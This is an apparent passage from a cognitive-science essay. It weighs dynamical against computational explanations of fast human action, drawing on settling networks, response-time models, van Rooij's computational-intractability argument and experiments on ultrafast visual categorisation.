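Networks that process their input in a single sweep also cannot revise an early interpretation to fit the whole input. *Constraint satisfaction*, a page from an online textbook on computational neuroscience, contrasts these networks with settling networks, whose units influence one another in both directions and so can revise one another's activity.

Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues (1986), in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, modelled the Necker cube with a small network of 16 units in two groups of eight, one group for each way of seeing the cube. Each unit stands for a hypothesis about one corner, such as "this is the lower left corner of the front face". Weights are positive between hypotheses that fit together and negative between those that conflict. If each unit is either on or off, the network has 65,536 possible states. When the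 input from the drawing was weak compared with the weights, the network virtually always settled into one of the two states that correspond to the ways people see the cube. With strong input, it occasionally settled on an impossible cube with two front faces.

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, explained why networks of this kind come to rest. Let s_i be 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off. Let w_ij be the weight between units i and j, and let the bias b_i be the support that unit i receives from outside. The energy of a state is then

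$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}s_i s_j - \sum_i b_i s_i$$

The factor of one half corrects for the sum counting each pair twice. Energy, a term borrowed by analogy from physics, measures how badly a state violates the constraints. Two active units lower the energy if the weight between them is positive and raise it if the weight is negative.

Units update one at a time. Each adds up its total input, h_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j + b_i, and switches on if the total is positive or off if it is negative. If the weights are symmetric, so that w_ij equals w_ji, a change Δs_i in one unit alters the energy by

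$$\Delta E = -h_i\,\Delta s_i$$

A unit that switches on has Δs_i = 1 and a positive h_i, while one that switches off has Δs_i = −1 and a negative h_i, so the energy falls in both cases. Since the number of states is finite, the network must eventually stop. It stops at a state whose energy no single change can lower, though another state may have lower energy.

A Hopfield network with asymmetric weights may never settle. Rojas (1996), in *The Hopfield Model*, gives a two-unit example that cycles through its four states for ever. However, Hopfield found that networks of 30 units with random, asymmetric weights usually settled after about four updates per unit. If each unit updated every 10 milliseconds, that would take about 40 milliseconds, although large networks whose constraints conflict may take far longer.

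### Two percepts and a small cue

A network with only two units shows how a slight change in context can alter the outcome. Let A and B stand for rival percepts, such as the two ways of seeing the cube. The weight between them is −2, and each has a bias of 1. The last column of the table gives the energies when something in the context adds 0.1 to the bias of A:

| State | Energy without the cue | Energy with the cue |
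|---|---|---|
| Neither percept | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | −1 | −1.1 |
| B alone | −1 | −1 |
| Both percepts | 0 | −0.1 |

States A and B are equally good without the cue, but adding it makes A the single best state. The units, the weight between them and the updating rule stay the same, so fixed components can produce sensitivity to a small cue.

Whether the network reaches the best state depends on how its units work. If they are strictly on or off and start from off, whichever updates first switches on and keeps the other off, regardless of the cue. Graded units behave differently. Let each activation take any value from 0 to 1 and change at a rate equal to the unit's input:

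$$\frac{ds_A}{dt} = 1.1 - 2s_B, \qquad \frac{ds_B}{dt} = 1 - 2s_A$$

Both activations start at 0 and begin to rise, but A rises slightly faster. The more active A becomes, the more it suppresses B, so its lead d grows according to dd/dt = 0.1 + 2d. After about 1.5 units of time, A is fully on and B fully off. A cue of 0.01, ten times weaker, gives the same result after 2.7 units. If one unit of time is 10 milliseconds, the weaker cue takes only about 12 milliseconds longer. Random fluctuations larger than the cue could still make B win, in which case the cue would only make A more likely to win.

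The outcome also depends on the system's earlier state. If B is already on when the cue arrives, the input to A is 1.1 − 2 = −0.9, so A stays off. The cue would have to exceed 1 to dislodge B. This is hysteresis, as in the experiments with "say" and "stay". Again, it requires no change to the components.

The dynamicists can hardly object to this mechanism, because Hollis and colleagues use this kind of network as an analogy for their own proposal. In the analogy, all the possible ways of seeing the Necker cube are active in the network and none is yet dominant, while the weights supply the gradient of uncertainty. They consider the network's likeness to real neurons crude. Even so, the network, like Grey Walter's tortoises, counts against their premise that stable components do not respond to small changes in context.

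The mechanism is not exclusive to computational accounts, since Schöner (2019), a dynamical theorist, also describes decisions in terms of strongly interconnected neural networks and their attractors. Whether such networks count as computational or dynamical is a separate question. McClelland (2010), in *Emergence in Cognitive Science*, also points to decision models in which groups of units compete until one suppresses the rest. The winning group's final activity can still reflect how strongly the evidence supported it, and this can affect the decision's speed and confidence.

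### Context as a control signal

The cue in the two-percept network is an input that adds evidence for one outcome. Context can also act as a control signal, which changes how much each part of the system contributes. Psychologists often study this with the Stroop task, in which a person sees, for example, the word "red" in green ink and must name the colour of the ink. Suppose that the word favours "red" with a strength of 3 and the ink favours "green" with a strength of 2. Without a control signal, the system's response is "red". If the instruction to name the ink doubles the influence of the colour pathway, the response becomes "green", by 4 to 3, although the processing within each pathway is unchanged.

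O'Reilly and colleagues trace such signals to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which keeps the current instruction active. The basal ganglia act as a gate that determines when a new instruction replaces the old one. The gate can also use one piece of information to route another. For example, Max does the hitting in "Max hit" but is struck in "Max was hit", so the word "was" redirects "Max" to a different role in memory. On this account, the basal ganglia learn by trial and error which gate settings bring reward, so the gate does not need a little person to operate it.

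O'Reilly and colleagues fit this mechanism into a broader account of how the brain balances sensitivity to context with systematicity, the ability to apply the same operation to new material whatever its content. Human thought is strongly sensitive to context, but people can also tell that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical although it makes no sense. A system that treats every situation as unique cannot be systematic, while one that processes each feature separately can be, but misses exceptions and interactions between features.

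O'Reilly and colleagues argue that the brain combines systems with different strengths. In the evolutionarily older hippocampus, cerebellum and basal ganglia, relatively few neurons are active at a time, and each tends to fire only in particular contexts. The neocortex extracts regularities that carry over to new cases, and its prefrontal part is the most systematic of all. The context-sensitive systems respond first, and slower, more systematic processing takes over if they find no match. This reverses the picture that Hollis and colleagues criticise, in which general rules are the basis of cognition and context interferes with them.

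The account fits what people find easy and hard, but it is a proposal about the whole brain based on models of its parts. O'Reilly and colleagues describe their step-by-step account of how the brain multiplies 42 by 17 as informed speculation. Changing the control signal by replacing an instruction in the prefrontal cortex takes a few hundred milliseconds, which is quick enough to change tasks between trials of an experiment but probably too slow for the falling cup. Any control signal that helps with the catch must already be in place when the cup slips, and the rest of the context must act as input. The computational theorist therefore relies on preparation here, as Kloos and Van Orden do.

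### Neural models in real time

Settling times in the examples above depend on what one unit of model time represents, and a modeller who can choose it freely can make almost any model look fast enough. Eliasmith, in *Dynamics, Control, and Cognition*, makes this complaint against all three main approaches:

- In SOAR, Allen Newell's symbolic model of cognition, each rule takes about 10 milliseconds to apply. One rule merely registers that a light is on, while another checks several conditions and launches a new operation, yet both take the same time.
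- Connectionists seldom tie the time step of a settling network to anything in the nervous system.
- Dynamicists write equations in real time, but their parameters often summarise so much neural detail that nobody can measure them independently.

The last criticism applies the dynamicists' argument about time to their own models. In the finger equation, for example, the parameter *a* sets the pace of the whole system, but its value does not come from measurements of single neurons.

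Eliasmith's alternative is the neural engineering framework, which he developed with Charles Anderson. The modeller begins with model neurons whose response properties and time constants match measurements from the relevant part of the brain. The activity of a population of these neurons represents a quantity, such as eye position. The modeller then writes a differential equation for how that quantity should change, using control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems towards desired states, and calculates the connection weights that make the population follow the equation. The resulting model has an explicit function and a time course that depends on measurable properties of neurons.

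One of the framework's basic circuits is the integrator, which adds up its input over time and so can serve as a memory. After a brief pulse, the current in a single cell may fade within about 5 milliseconds, but a suitably connected population can hold the signal for around 10 seconds. A simplified equation shows how. Let x be the remembered quantity, τ the time constant of a cell, and k the fraction of x that the population feeds back to itself:

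$$\tau\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + kx$$

The memory then fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − k). Stretching a time constant of 5 milliseconds to 10 seconds requires a k of 0.9995. If k is even slightly above 1, the activity grows instead of fading. Feedback can turn fast cells into a slow system only if the weights are very precise.

Eliasmith also applied the framework to reasoning. In the Wason task, people see four cards and a rule of the form "if P, then Q", and must choose the cards that could disprove the rule. The correct choice is P and not-Q, but more than 90 per cent of people choose something else, usually P and Q or P alone. They do much better when the rule is about permission, such as "if someone is drinking alcohol, then that person is over 21". Eliasmith's model, BioSLIE, has about 17,000 simulated neurons and learns to select P and Q in the abstract context and P and not-Q in the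 permission context. A context signal switches it between the two. After training with rules about drinking and driving, the model gave the right answer to a new rule about voting.

Here, context clearly changes what the same machinery does with a rule. On the new rule, the two correct answers had match scores of 0.38 and 0.35, modestly above the 0.27 for the nearest wrong one. Eliasmith acknowledges that the model is much faster than people, probably because it includes only a few of the brain areas that they use. Realistic neurons were therefore not enough to give the model a realistic response time. They give at best a lower limit on how long such a transformation takes.

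Eliasmith also rejects the idea that brain, body and world form a single system with no useful internal boundaries. Bodies have mass, so they slow signals from the brain to the world, whereas one area of the brain can influence another without that delay. Eliasmith sees this difference as a reason to treat the brain as a distinct controller of the body. Dotov uses a similar difference in timescale to argue that the slow body and surroundings constrain the fast brain.

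### Models of human response times

Other computational modellers start from measured response times. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence for one of two options builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a boundary, and the person then responds. If the evidence drifts at an average rate v, the noise has strength σ and the boundaries lie at a distance a on either side of the starting point, the average decision time is

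$$T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{av}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

With v and σ both equal to 1, moving the boundaries from 1 to 2 cuts errors from about 12 per cent to 2 per cent but makes decisions take two and a half times as long. According to *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks*, such models accurately describe the shape of this trade-off in people but cannot take images as input. The modeller therefore has to specify how much evidence a picture provides.

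Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, joined a visual network to a model of accumulating evidence. Their data came from an online game in which players indicate which way the central bird in a group is facing while ignoring the birds around it. The network turns the raw image into a rate of evidence for each of four directions, and the first direction whose total reaches a threshold becomes the response. Jaffe and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 75 experienced players and tested it on images they had held back. The models' average response times correlated with the players' at 0.99. People are slower when the surrounding birds face a different way from the central one, and the models also captured how much this context slowed each player, with a correlation of 0.77.

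The second figure is more impressive, since a model fitted to a person's response times should at least get their average right. But the models did not reproduce the pattern of errors in the players' fastest responses. When the surrounding birds pointed the wrong way, players made more errors on fast trials, while the models made more on slow ones. Jaffe and colleagues suggest that the visual part of the model lacks the changes that occur in people's visual processing during a trial. The model includes the time vision takes in a fitted allowance for everything other than the decision, so it does not explain why vision is as fast as it is.

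In *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders*, Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues (2025) trained their model to recognise handwritten digits and did not fit it to any human data. One network converts an image into firing rates for a population of simulated neurons, which then produce random spikes. A second network estimates the probability of each digit from the spikes so far, and the model responds once its uncertainty falls below a threshold. Calculating these probabilities directly would be impractical, so the second network learns in advance to estimate them. Training is slow, but each new estimate then needs only a quick pass through the network.

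The model reproduced several features of human response times. Most responses are fairly quick, with a long tail of slow ones, and harder images take longer. Response time also follows Hick's law, increasing by roughly the same amount each time the number of options doubles. Johnson and colleagues did not fit the model to these patterns, so their appearance supports the idea that people accumulate noisy evidence. But the model's time has arbitrary units, and converting it to seconds requires human data, so the model explains the pattern of response times better than their absolute speed.

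*Spiking Neural Models for Decision-Making Tasks with Learning* (2025) presents a network of spiking neurons that learns to make correct decisions, and proves that the network's behaviour is close to that of the drift-diffusion model. The gradual build-up of evidence can therefore arise from many neurons acting together, and need not be a separate mental component.

### Where the weights come from

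A dynamicist can accept that all these models work and still object, as Hollis and colleagues do, that the order in the components themselves needs explaining. A modeller decided that there would be two rival percepts and chose a weight of −2 for them. Hopfield likewise assumed that experience or inheritance had already produced the weights.

Learning explains much of how the weights are set. Under one of Hopfield's rules, the connection between two units strengthens when both are active and weakens when only one is. Rumelhart and colleagues set the weights of another network according to how often features occurred together in real rooms. As McClelland describes it, activating "oven" and "sink" led the network to settle on a kitchen, though it had no unit for kitchens. The kitchen schema arose from simpler units and experience. The network could also accommodate a sofa more easily in a bedroom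 than in a bathroom.

The objection is stronger against the choice of units and inputs. Hopfield assumed that earlier processing had already extracted useful features from an image. O'Reilly and colleagues concede that the designers of a successful connectionist model of reading aloud carefully tuned its input features by hand, and so solved an important part of the problem that the network was supposed to solve. Similarly, researchers chose the variable φ and the form of the finger equation to suit a task they had already narrowed down to two moving fingers.

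These choices matter most for context. The two-percept network responds to a cue of 0.1 because it has an input for that cue, and BioSLIE switches between two contexts because Eliasmith gave it a signal that distinguishes them. No designer has marked the relevant details in advance for the person with the cup, so the frame problem remains.

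## Van Rooij's argument that self-organisation takes time too

Dynamical and computational theorists both explain the speed of the catch partly by preparation. Preparing and acting both involve satisfying many constraints at once, and Iris van Rooij's 2012 commentary is about how long that takes. She doubted that describing cognition as self-organised goes very far towards meeting the challenges that she agreed computational accounts face. Her argument has four steps:

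1. According to the dynamicists, cognitive behaviour emerges when brain and body reconfigure to satisfy the constraints of the task and the surroundings.
2. This explains how people act aptly within fractions of a second only if the reconfiguring is itself fast and reliably ends in the right configuration.
3. For certain systems of constraints, no procedure can reliably do this in a realistic time, whether it is modular, local, centralised or self-organised.
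4. Dynamicists therefore still have to explain how human brains and bodies satisfy their constraints in real time.

The dynamicists themselves propose the first step, and the second follows from what they want to explain. A heated liquid organises itself into rolls and a snowflake into a six-sided crystal, but it doesn't follow that either must do so in a quarter of a second. A system without a controller can organise itself quickly or slowly, and even the finger model could settle at either speed.

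The third step introduces a different source of delay. The finger model slows down because its valley becomes flat, whereas the delay van Rooij describes depends on how many parts the system has and how the constraints connect them. This step draws on computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require.

### Polynomial time, exponential time and NP-hardness

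Let n be the size of a problem, such as the number of body parts a system has to coordinate. A procedure takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². It takes exponential time if each added part multiplies the number of steps by a constant, as with 2ⁿ.

Van Rooij (2015), in *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science’s blessing*, illustrates the difference with a procedure that takes 2ⁿ steps and runs at 1,000 steps per second. It would take about 12 days when n is 30 and about 35 millennia when n is 50. At the same rate, a procedure that takes n² steps would finish in 0.9 and 2.5 seconds for the same values of n.

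Faster machinery makes little difference. In *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017) report that a machine that is in effect 100 times faster still takes 130,312 days, or about 357 years, to perform 2⁵⁰ steps. A machine 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more parts in the same time, because each added part doubles the number of steps and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. People are bad at estimating this kind of growth. In *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, Van Rooij, Evans and colleagues cite an experiment in which people estimated the product of the numbers from 1 to 8 at about 500, when it is 40,320.

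For many problems, such as Sudoku, checking a proposed solution is easy even though finding one seems hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class of those it can also solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time procedure for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP.

Van Rooij's argument assumes that P and NP are different classes, as most computer scientists believe. If they were the same, every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time solution. The conjecture that they differ remains unproved, although *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes two proofs from November 2026 of an algebraic analogue. If the conjecture is true, every procedure for an NP-hard problem takes longer than polynomial time on infinitely many inputs.

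This is the basis for the words "no procedure" in the third step. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) explain in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* that the result covers any finite procedure, including one that a natural physical system carries out. It applies, for instance, to recurrent neural networks and cellular automata, which are grids of simple cells that each respond only to their neighbours. A cellular automaton has no controller, and its patterns are standard examples of self-organisation, so lacking a controller is not enough to escape the limit. Theorists have proposed other ways to escape it, such as continuous physical processes, approximation, rules of thumb and help from the surroundings, but each needs its own argument.

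### An illustration with 50 linked parts

Suppose a body has 50 parts, each part can be in one of three states, and linked parts must be in different states. The situation may also rule out particular states, for example if one hand is already pressed against the table. There are 3⁵⁰ possible configurations, or about 7 × 10²³. Even if each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons could test 1,000 configurations per second, testing them all would take about 265 years.

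If the links can form any network, finding a configuration that meets every constraint is NP-hard. This problem generalises the task of colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow lists the map problem among tens of thousands of equivalent problems, so that a fast method for one would provide fast methods for all.

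Now suppose that the links form a tree, branching from the trunk to the shoulders, elbows and fingers without any loops. The system can start at the tips and work inwards, comparing the three states of each part with the three states of the next part in, and crossing out any inner state that has no compatible outer state. Each link takes at most nine pair checks, so a tree of 50 parts, which has 49 links, takes at most 49 × 9 = 441. The system then picks any remaining state at the trunk and follows compatible states back out to the tips, without having to undo a choice. At 1,000 checks per second, the checks take less than half a second, and less still if separate branches work at the same time. No central planner is necessary, since each part needs information only from its neighbours.

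The number of possible configurations is the same in both cases, so a vast number alone does not make a problem hard. The difficulty comes from loops. If four parts are all linked to one another, any single link is easy to satisfy, but no assignment of three states satisfies all six. In a large network, a conflict like this may show up only after dozens of choices, some of which the system must then undo. This is true whether the system is a central planner, a set of mental modules or a collection of muscles pulling on one another.

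Constraints can also make a problem harder while reducing the number of acceptable outcomes. With no states ruled out in advance, the 50-part tree has about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ acceptable configurations. Adding links can only lower this number, but it may turn the tree into a tangled network in which the remaining configurations are much harder to find. So although constraints narrow down what a person might do, as Hollis and colleagues stress, a more constrained body does not necessarily settle faster.

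Even when the constraints are easy, the settling process has to suit them. Suppose that a part changes state only if doing so reduces the number of broken constraints, much as a unit in Hopfield's network switches only if this lowers the energy. Six parts are enough for such a system to get stuck:

- Part A is in state 1, and its three neighbours B, C and D are in states 1, 2 and 3.
- B has two other neighbours, E and F, which are in states 2 and 3.

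A and B clash, but each would clash with one of its neighbours whatever state it took, so no part moves. The system has quickly settled in the wrong configuration, even though the links form a tree and two changes would solve the problem (E to state 3, then B to state 2).

That is why the word "reliably" matters in van Rooij's argument. Hopfield's networks can also settle in a state that is not the best one. In *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity*, van Rooij (2018) lists finding the best state of a settling network among reportedly intractable models, along with models of vision, planning, analogy and decision-making.

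### How far the argument reaches

None of this shows that any particular human task is hard. To show that catching a cup is hard, a theorist would have to write down the constraints on the catch and prove that they are hard to satisfy, but the constraints might turn out to resemble the tree.

A proof of NP-hardness applies to a whole family of cases, but a person faces only one at a time. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that P and NP could differ while existing solvers still worked well on the problems people care about. If hard cases are rare in ordinary life, a system could be fast nearly all the time, but the theorist would then have to explain why they are rare.

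Van Rooij's argument also depends on the size of the problems people solve. *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence* (Besold and Robere, 2013) discusses the Tractable Cognition thesis, which holds that computational tractability limits human cognitive capacities because brains are finite and have limited resources. But human problems are finite too, and critics can reply that NP-hardness concerns how the work grows as problems get larger without limit. With the best known methods for the three-colour problem, the number of steps grows by about a third with each added part. A problem with 50 parts takes roughly a million steps, which an ordinary computer can manage easily, while one with 200 parts takes more than 10²⁴. Van Rooij answers that vision, categorisation, language learning and belief formation all work on inputs of intermediate to large size. This is plausible for those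 capacities, but less obvious for reaching with one arm.

Formal hardness is also an imperfect guide to what people find difficult. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews several areas where complexity theory helps explain human performance, and one case of social reasoning where the apparent difficulty for people does not match the computational difficulty.

A dynamicist may object that the body does not search for the right configuration but falls into one, and that the catch succeeds if that configuration is good enough. But the 50-part problem already accepts any configuration that meets the constraints, and it is still NP-hard. A dynamicist who would also accept configurations that break some constraints has to specify which ones. A slightly awkward grip may not matter, but if the trunk fails to balance the reaching arm, the person could fall. Once the dynamicist specifies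 this, one can ask how hard the looser problem is.

The argument does not favour the computational side either. Van Rooij points out that connectionists have called symbolic theories intractable, and Bayesians have said the same of theories based on logic, although connectionist and Bayesian theories can be intractable too. She thinks that dynamical theories and theories based on simple rules of thumb also become intractable when researchers extend them beyond toy problems. People may still catch cups through self-organisation, but dynamicists cannot count speed in its favour until they explain where the speed comes from.

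### Restricting a theory until it is tractable

Van Rooij's commentary also offered dynamicists a methodology for taking up this challenge. Her other papers explain in detail how to carry out such an analysis. In the 2014 paper, van Rooij, Wright and colleagues call theirs "tractability analysis", and the 2018 talk adds tests on people. Applied to constraint satisfaction, the method has four stages:

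1. State the theory formally, as a function from a set of constraints to the configuration that a person reaches.
2. Prove whether this function is tractable for every input the theory allows.
3. If it is not, look for restrictions on the inputs that would make it tractable and that could plausibly hold in ordinary life. If there are none, revise the theory.
4. Check whether the situations people actually face obey the restrictions, and test in the laboratory whether performance breaks down when they do not.

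Van Rooij and colleagues compare this to explaining how birds fly. A bird flies well in ordinary air but may fail in a storm whose winds shift in arbitrarily complex ways. A full explanation of its success therefore has to include the normal range of conditions as well as its wings and muscles.

An intractable theory may therefore be nearly right. In the 2015 paper, van Rooij distinguishes a theory that gets a capacity wrong from an overgeneralisation, which is merely too general. An overgeneralisation gives the correct output in every situation that people can handle, but it also covers situations that they cannot. Suppose a theorist proposes that the body can satisfy any network of links among its 50 parts. If real bodies only face trees, this theory is intractable even though it describes every real case correctly. The theorist can repair it by limiting it to trees.

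Any restriction of a tractable theory is also tractable, and any generalisation of an intractable theory is also intractable. By comparing narrower and broader versions of a theory, a theorist can map the boundary between the tractable and intractable ones and learn how general a human capacity could be. For this reason van Rooij regards intractability as a useful guide for theorists of every school. *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2010) likewise recommends revising an intractable theory rather than keeping it and supposing that people compute it by rules of thumb.

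The restriction need not be as severe as a ban on loops. Suppose that removing k parts from the 50-part network would leave no loops. The system can then try every combination of states for those k parts and solve the rest as a tree each time. If k is 3, there are 27 combinations and at most 46 links among the remaining 47 parts, so about 11,000 pair checks are enough, plus at most a few thousand for links to the three removed parts. If k is 20, the same method can need more than 900 billion checks. Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable when some procedure solves it in a time of the form

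$$f(k)\,n^c$$

where c is a constant and f may grow as fast as it likes. The explosive growth then depends only on k, so large problems remain manageable as long as k stays small.

Van Rooij, Evans and colleagues used Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy to show that guesswork is a poor way to find the right k. Gentner holds that people understand an analogy by matching the relations in one structure to those in another, for example planets orbiting the sun to electrons orbiting a nucleus. Two structures of only six elements each allow 13,327 matchings. Earlier researchers had found that their program ran more slowly on an analogy between a composer and a general than on the one between the solar system and the atom. They suspected that the composer analogy was harder because its structures were "flat", with few relations nested inside other relations.

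Van Rooij and colleagues proved, on an assumption similar to P ≠ NP, that the problem remains intractable even when flatness is low, so flatness is not what makes it hard. The problem becomes tractable if each structure has few objects. The solar system and the atom have two objects each, while the composer and general structures have six. The earlier researchers had inferred too much from one program's behaviour, since a different program might have been fast on the same inputs. Dynamicists risk a similar mistake if they conclude that constraints are easy because a simulation settles quickly, or hard because it settles slowly.

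Zeppi and Blokpoel applied the method to a claim about people's surroundings. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki had proposed that imitation, teaching and social norms make people more alike, which makes it feasible to work out what others intend. Zeppi and Blokpoel expressed the proposal as limits on a Bayesian model of how an observer infers someone's goals from their actions. Limiting the number of observed actions is not known to make the problem tractable. Limiting how many goals a person pursues at once helps if there are also few possibilities for each goal. They found no mechanism in Zawidzki's account that would impose the second limit, and suggested that researchers might look for one. Their result concerns one model of one ability, but it shows that "the surroundings constrain behaviour" is too vague to explain speed, because only some constraints help and it takes analysis to tell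 which.

For the falling cup, synergies are a promising restriction that dynamicists already have. If 50 parts act as five groups of ten, and each group has three patterns, the system has only 3⁵ = 243 configurations to consider. But the right groups must first be formed, and 50 parts can be divided into five groups of ten in about 4 × 10²⁹ ways. As the tree showed, so large a number does not prove that finding a good grouping is hard. Anatomy, years of practice or evolution may have left only a few groupings available. However, *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) examines three proposals that use evolution to explain why the mind is tractable, and argues that each still faces an intractability challenge. To answer both van Rooij's argument and Dotov's objection to soft assembly, a dynamicist would have to specify the constraints that select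 a grouping for the catch, prove that they are tractable, and show that people fumble when the constraints become more tangled.

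## What the fastest human responses show

The faster people can act, the harder van Rooij's challenge is to meet. A settling process that takes half a second could explain how someone chooses a seat on a train, but not how they catch a falling cup. Experimenters have measured the fastest choices mainly with photographs, which can be as complex as everyday scenes and still appear at a precisely known moment.

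People debating ultrafast cognition often confuse three durations in these experiments. Exposure time is how long the picture stays on the screen. The time to the first neural difference is how long brain activity takes to begin to differ between, say, pictures with an animal and pictures without one. Response time runs from the picture's appearance to the start of the person's movement. A short exposure does not imply a fast response, because someone can still be working out what they saw after the picture has disappeared.

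### Animals and faces

Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot measured how quickly people can categorise photographs in *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996). They flashed unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked people to respond only to those that contained an animal. People were right 94 per cent of the time, with a median response time of 445 milliseconds. Scalp electrodes detected a difference between trials with and without an animal after about 150 milliseconds, so Thorpe and colleagues concluded that the visual processing needed for the task can take less than 150 milliseconds. Mistaking the exposure time for the response time would make people seem about 22 times faster than they were.

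Some very quick responses are lucky guesses. To exclude them, researchers usually sort response times into bins of 10 milliseconds and look for the earliest bin in which correct responses clearly outnumber errors. By this measure, hand responses in such tasks begin at about 250 milliseconds.

Eyes can start moving sooner than hands. Kirchner and Thorpe (2006), in *Ultra-rapid object detection with saccadic eye movements*, showed 15 people two photographs at once, one on each side of the screen, again for 20 milliseconds. People had to look as quickly as possible towards the one with an animal, and they chose correctly 90 per cent of the time. In the pooled results, the earliest reliable eye movements began after 120 milliseconds. But the median was 228 milliseconds, and seven of the 15 people made no reliable eye movements before 160 milliseconds. Since the brain needs 20 to 25 milliseconds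 to launch an eye movement, Kirchner and Thorpe estimate that it can locate an animal in roughly 95 to 100 milliseconds.

Faces attract the eyes even faster. In *Fast saccades towards faces* (2010), Sébastien Crouzet, Kirchner and Thorpe found reliable eye movements towards faces after 100 to 110 milliseconds, with an average of about 140. People could not fully control these movements. When they were told to look at a vehicle, their quickest eye movements still tended to go to the face beside it.

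### Seeing an object and knowing what it is

Timing experiments can also test whether vision works in separate steps. Grill-Spector and Kanwisher (2003), in *Visual Recognition*, compared three tasks: saying whether a picture contained an object, saying what category the object belonged to, such as "car", and picking out a narrower kind, such as a jeep among cars. The pictures appeared for between 17 and 167 milliseconds. If people had to detect an object before they could categorise it, categorising should take longer than detecting or require a longer exposure. Categorising took no longer and required no more exposure, but picking out the narrower kind took about 100 milliseconds more.

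The experiments therefore count against a separate detection step, but suggest that finer identification takes further processing. People also don't always detect and categorise an object at the same time. The Temporal Dynamics Learning Center, a US research centre, describes work by Michael Mack and colleagues in which people detected upside-down or blurred objects before they could categorise them.

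Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013) used the shortest exposure in the debate, 13 milliseconds, in *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*. They showed people sequences of six or 12 unfamiliar photographs, each lasting between 13 and 80 milliseconds, with no gap between them. People had to say whether any picture matched a short description, such as "bear catching fish". They did better than chance even at 13 milliseconds, and even when they read the description only after the sequence had ended. When they correctly reported a target in a sequence of six, they also chose it over another picture that fitted the same description 73 per cent of the time.

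Potter and colleagues did not measure how quickly people answered. The photograph was on the screen for 13 milliseconds, but the question came at least 200 milliseconds after the sequence ended, and people could take as long as they liked over it. The next table sets the experiments side by side, with all times in milliseconds:

| Task | Exposure | First neural difference | Earliest reliable response | Typical response |
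|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond by hand to an animal | 20 | about 150 | about 250 | 445 |
| Look towards an animal | 20 | not measured | 120 | 228 |
| Look towards a face | 400 | not measured | 100–110 | about 140 |
| Report a described picture | 13–80 | not measured | not timed | not timed |

The 13-millisecond result is also less secure than it first appeared. Each photograph in a sequence is supposed to act as a mask, cutting short the processing of the one before. But photographs often contain empty areas, such as sky, which may leave part of the previous picture intact in the visual system. When other researchers repeated the experiment with photographs as masks, people again succeeded at 13 milliseconds. When they used images packed with coloured lines instead, people did no better than chance at 13 or 27 milliseconds, though they still succeeded at 53. Vanmarcke, Calders and Wagemans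 (2016), in *The Time-Course of Ultrarapid Categorization*, likewise report that in pilot tests with scrambled masks, people could only guess at 16 milliseconds.

These failures weaken the claim that 13 milliseconds of input is enough to understand a picture. They are little evidence of how fast people respond, and they do not affect the eye-movement results.

### Slow neurons and the hundred-step limit

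In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard turned the speed of behaviour into an argument about how the brain must compute. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, while people recognise a picture or understand a word within a few hundred. If one step takes 5 milliseconds and the whole act takes 500, then

$$\frac{500\ \text{ms}}{5\ \text{ms per step}} = 100\ \text{steps}$$

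Whatever procedure the brain uses, it can have at most about a hundred sequential steps. The limit is much tighter for the fastest eye movements. Activity takes about 10 milliseconds to reach each successive level of the visual system, so the 95 to 100 milliseconds available for finding the animal allow at most ten stages, and the retina uses up part of that time.

This excludes any model in which neurons carry out a long series of operations, such as a search through 10,000 familiar objects one at a time. It also excludes a network that needs hundreds of rounds of updating to settle. But models that work in parallel, or that have done most of their computing during learning, can pass the test, because the limit applies only to successive steps. Even SOAR, Newell's symbolic model, could apply about nine of its 10-millisecond rules in the time available, although nine may be too few to interpret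 a photograph.

Feldman and Ballard were arguing for connectionist models, which they helped to develop, and their argument does not rule out the computational approach as a whole. It assumes that the neuron is the basic unit and that each of its responses counts as one step. If single neurons can do more complicated work internally, the argument rules out even fewer models.

The same limit applies to self-organisation that works through neurons. Potter and colleagues cite an estimate that a signal needs at least 50 milliseconds to travel between lower and higher visual areas and back, so only two such exchanges fit into 120 milliseconds. Loops that run through the body and the surroundings are usually slower. In Kirchner and Thorpe's task, the photographs disappeared 100 milliseconds before the earliest reliable eye movements began, so people could not have found the animal by moving their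 eyes and seeing what changed. Brain, body and world may well have settled into a state of readiness before the photographs appeared, but the activity that led from the photographs to the response had to take place almost entirely in the brain.

### One pass through the visual system

Signals from the eye pass through several layers of neurons, and each neuron combines many inputs before it passes anything on. The network can therefore sort animals from trees and buildings while the signals travel, in a single forward sweep of activity with no signals returning to earlier layers. Wallot and Van Orden's objection in *ultrafast cognition*, that the journey from eye to hand can leave no time for deciding, would hold if nerves carried the picture unchanged to a central place where deciding then began.

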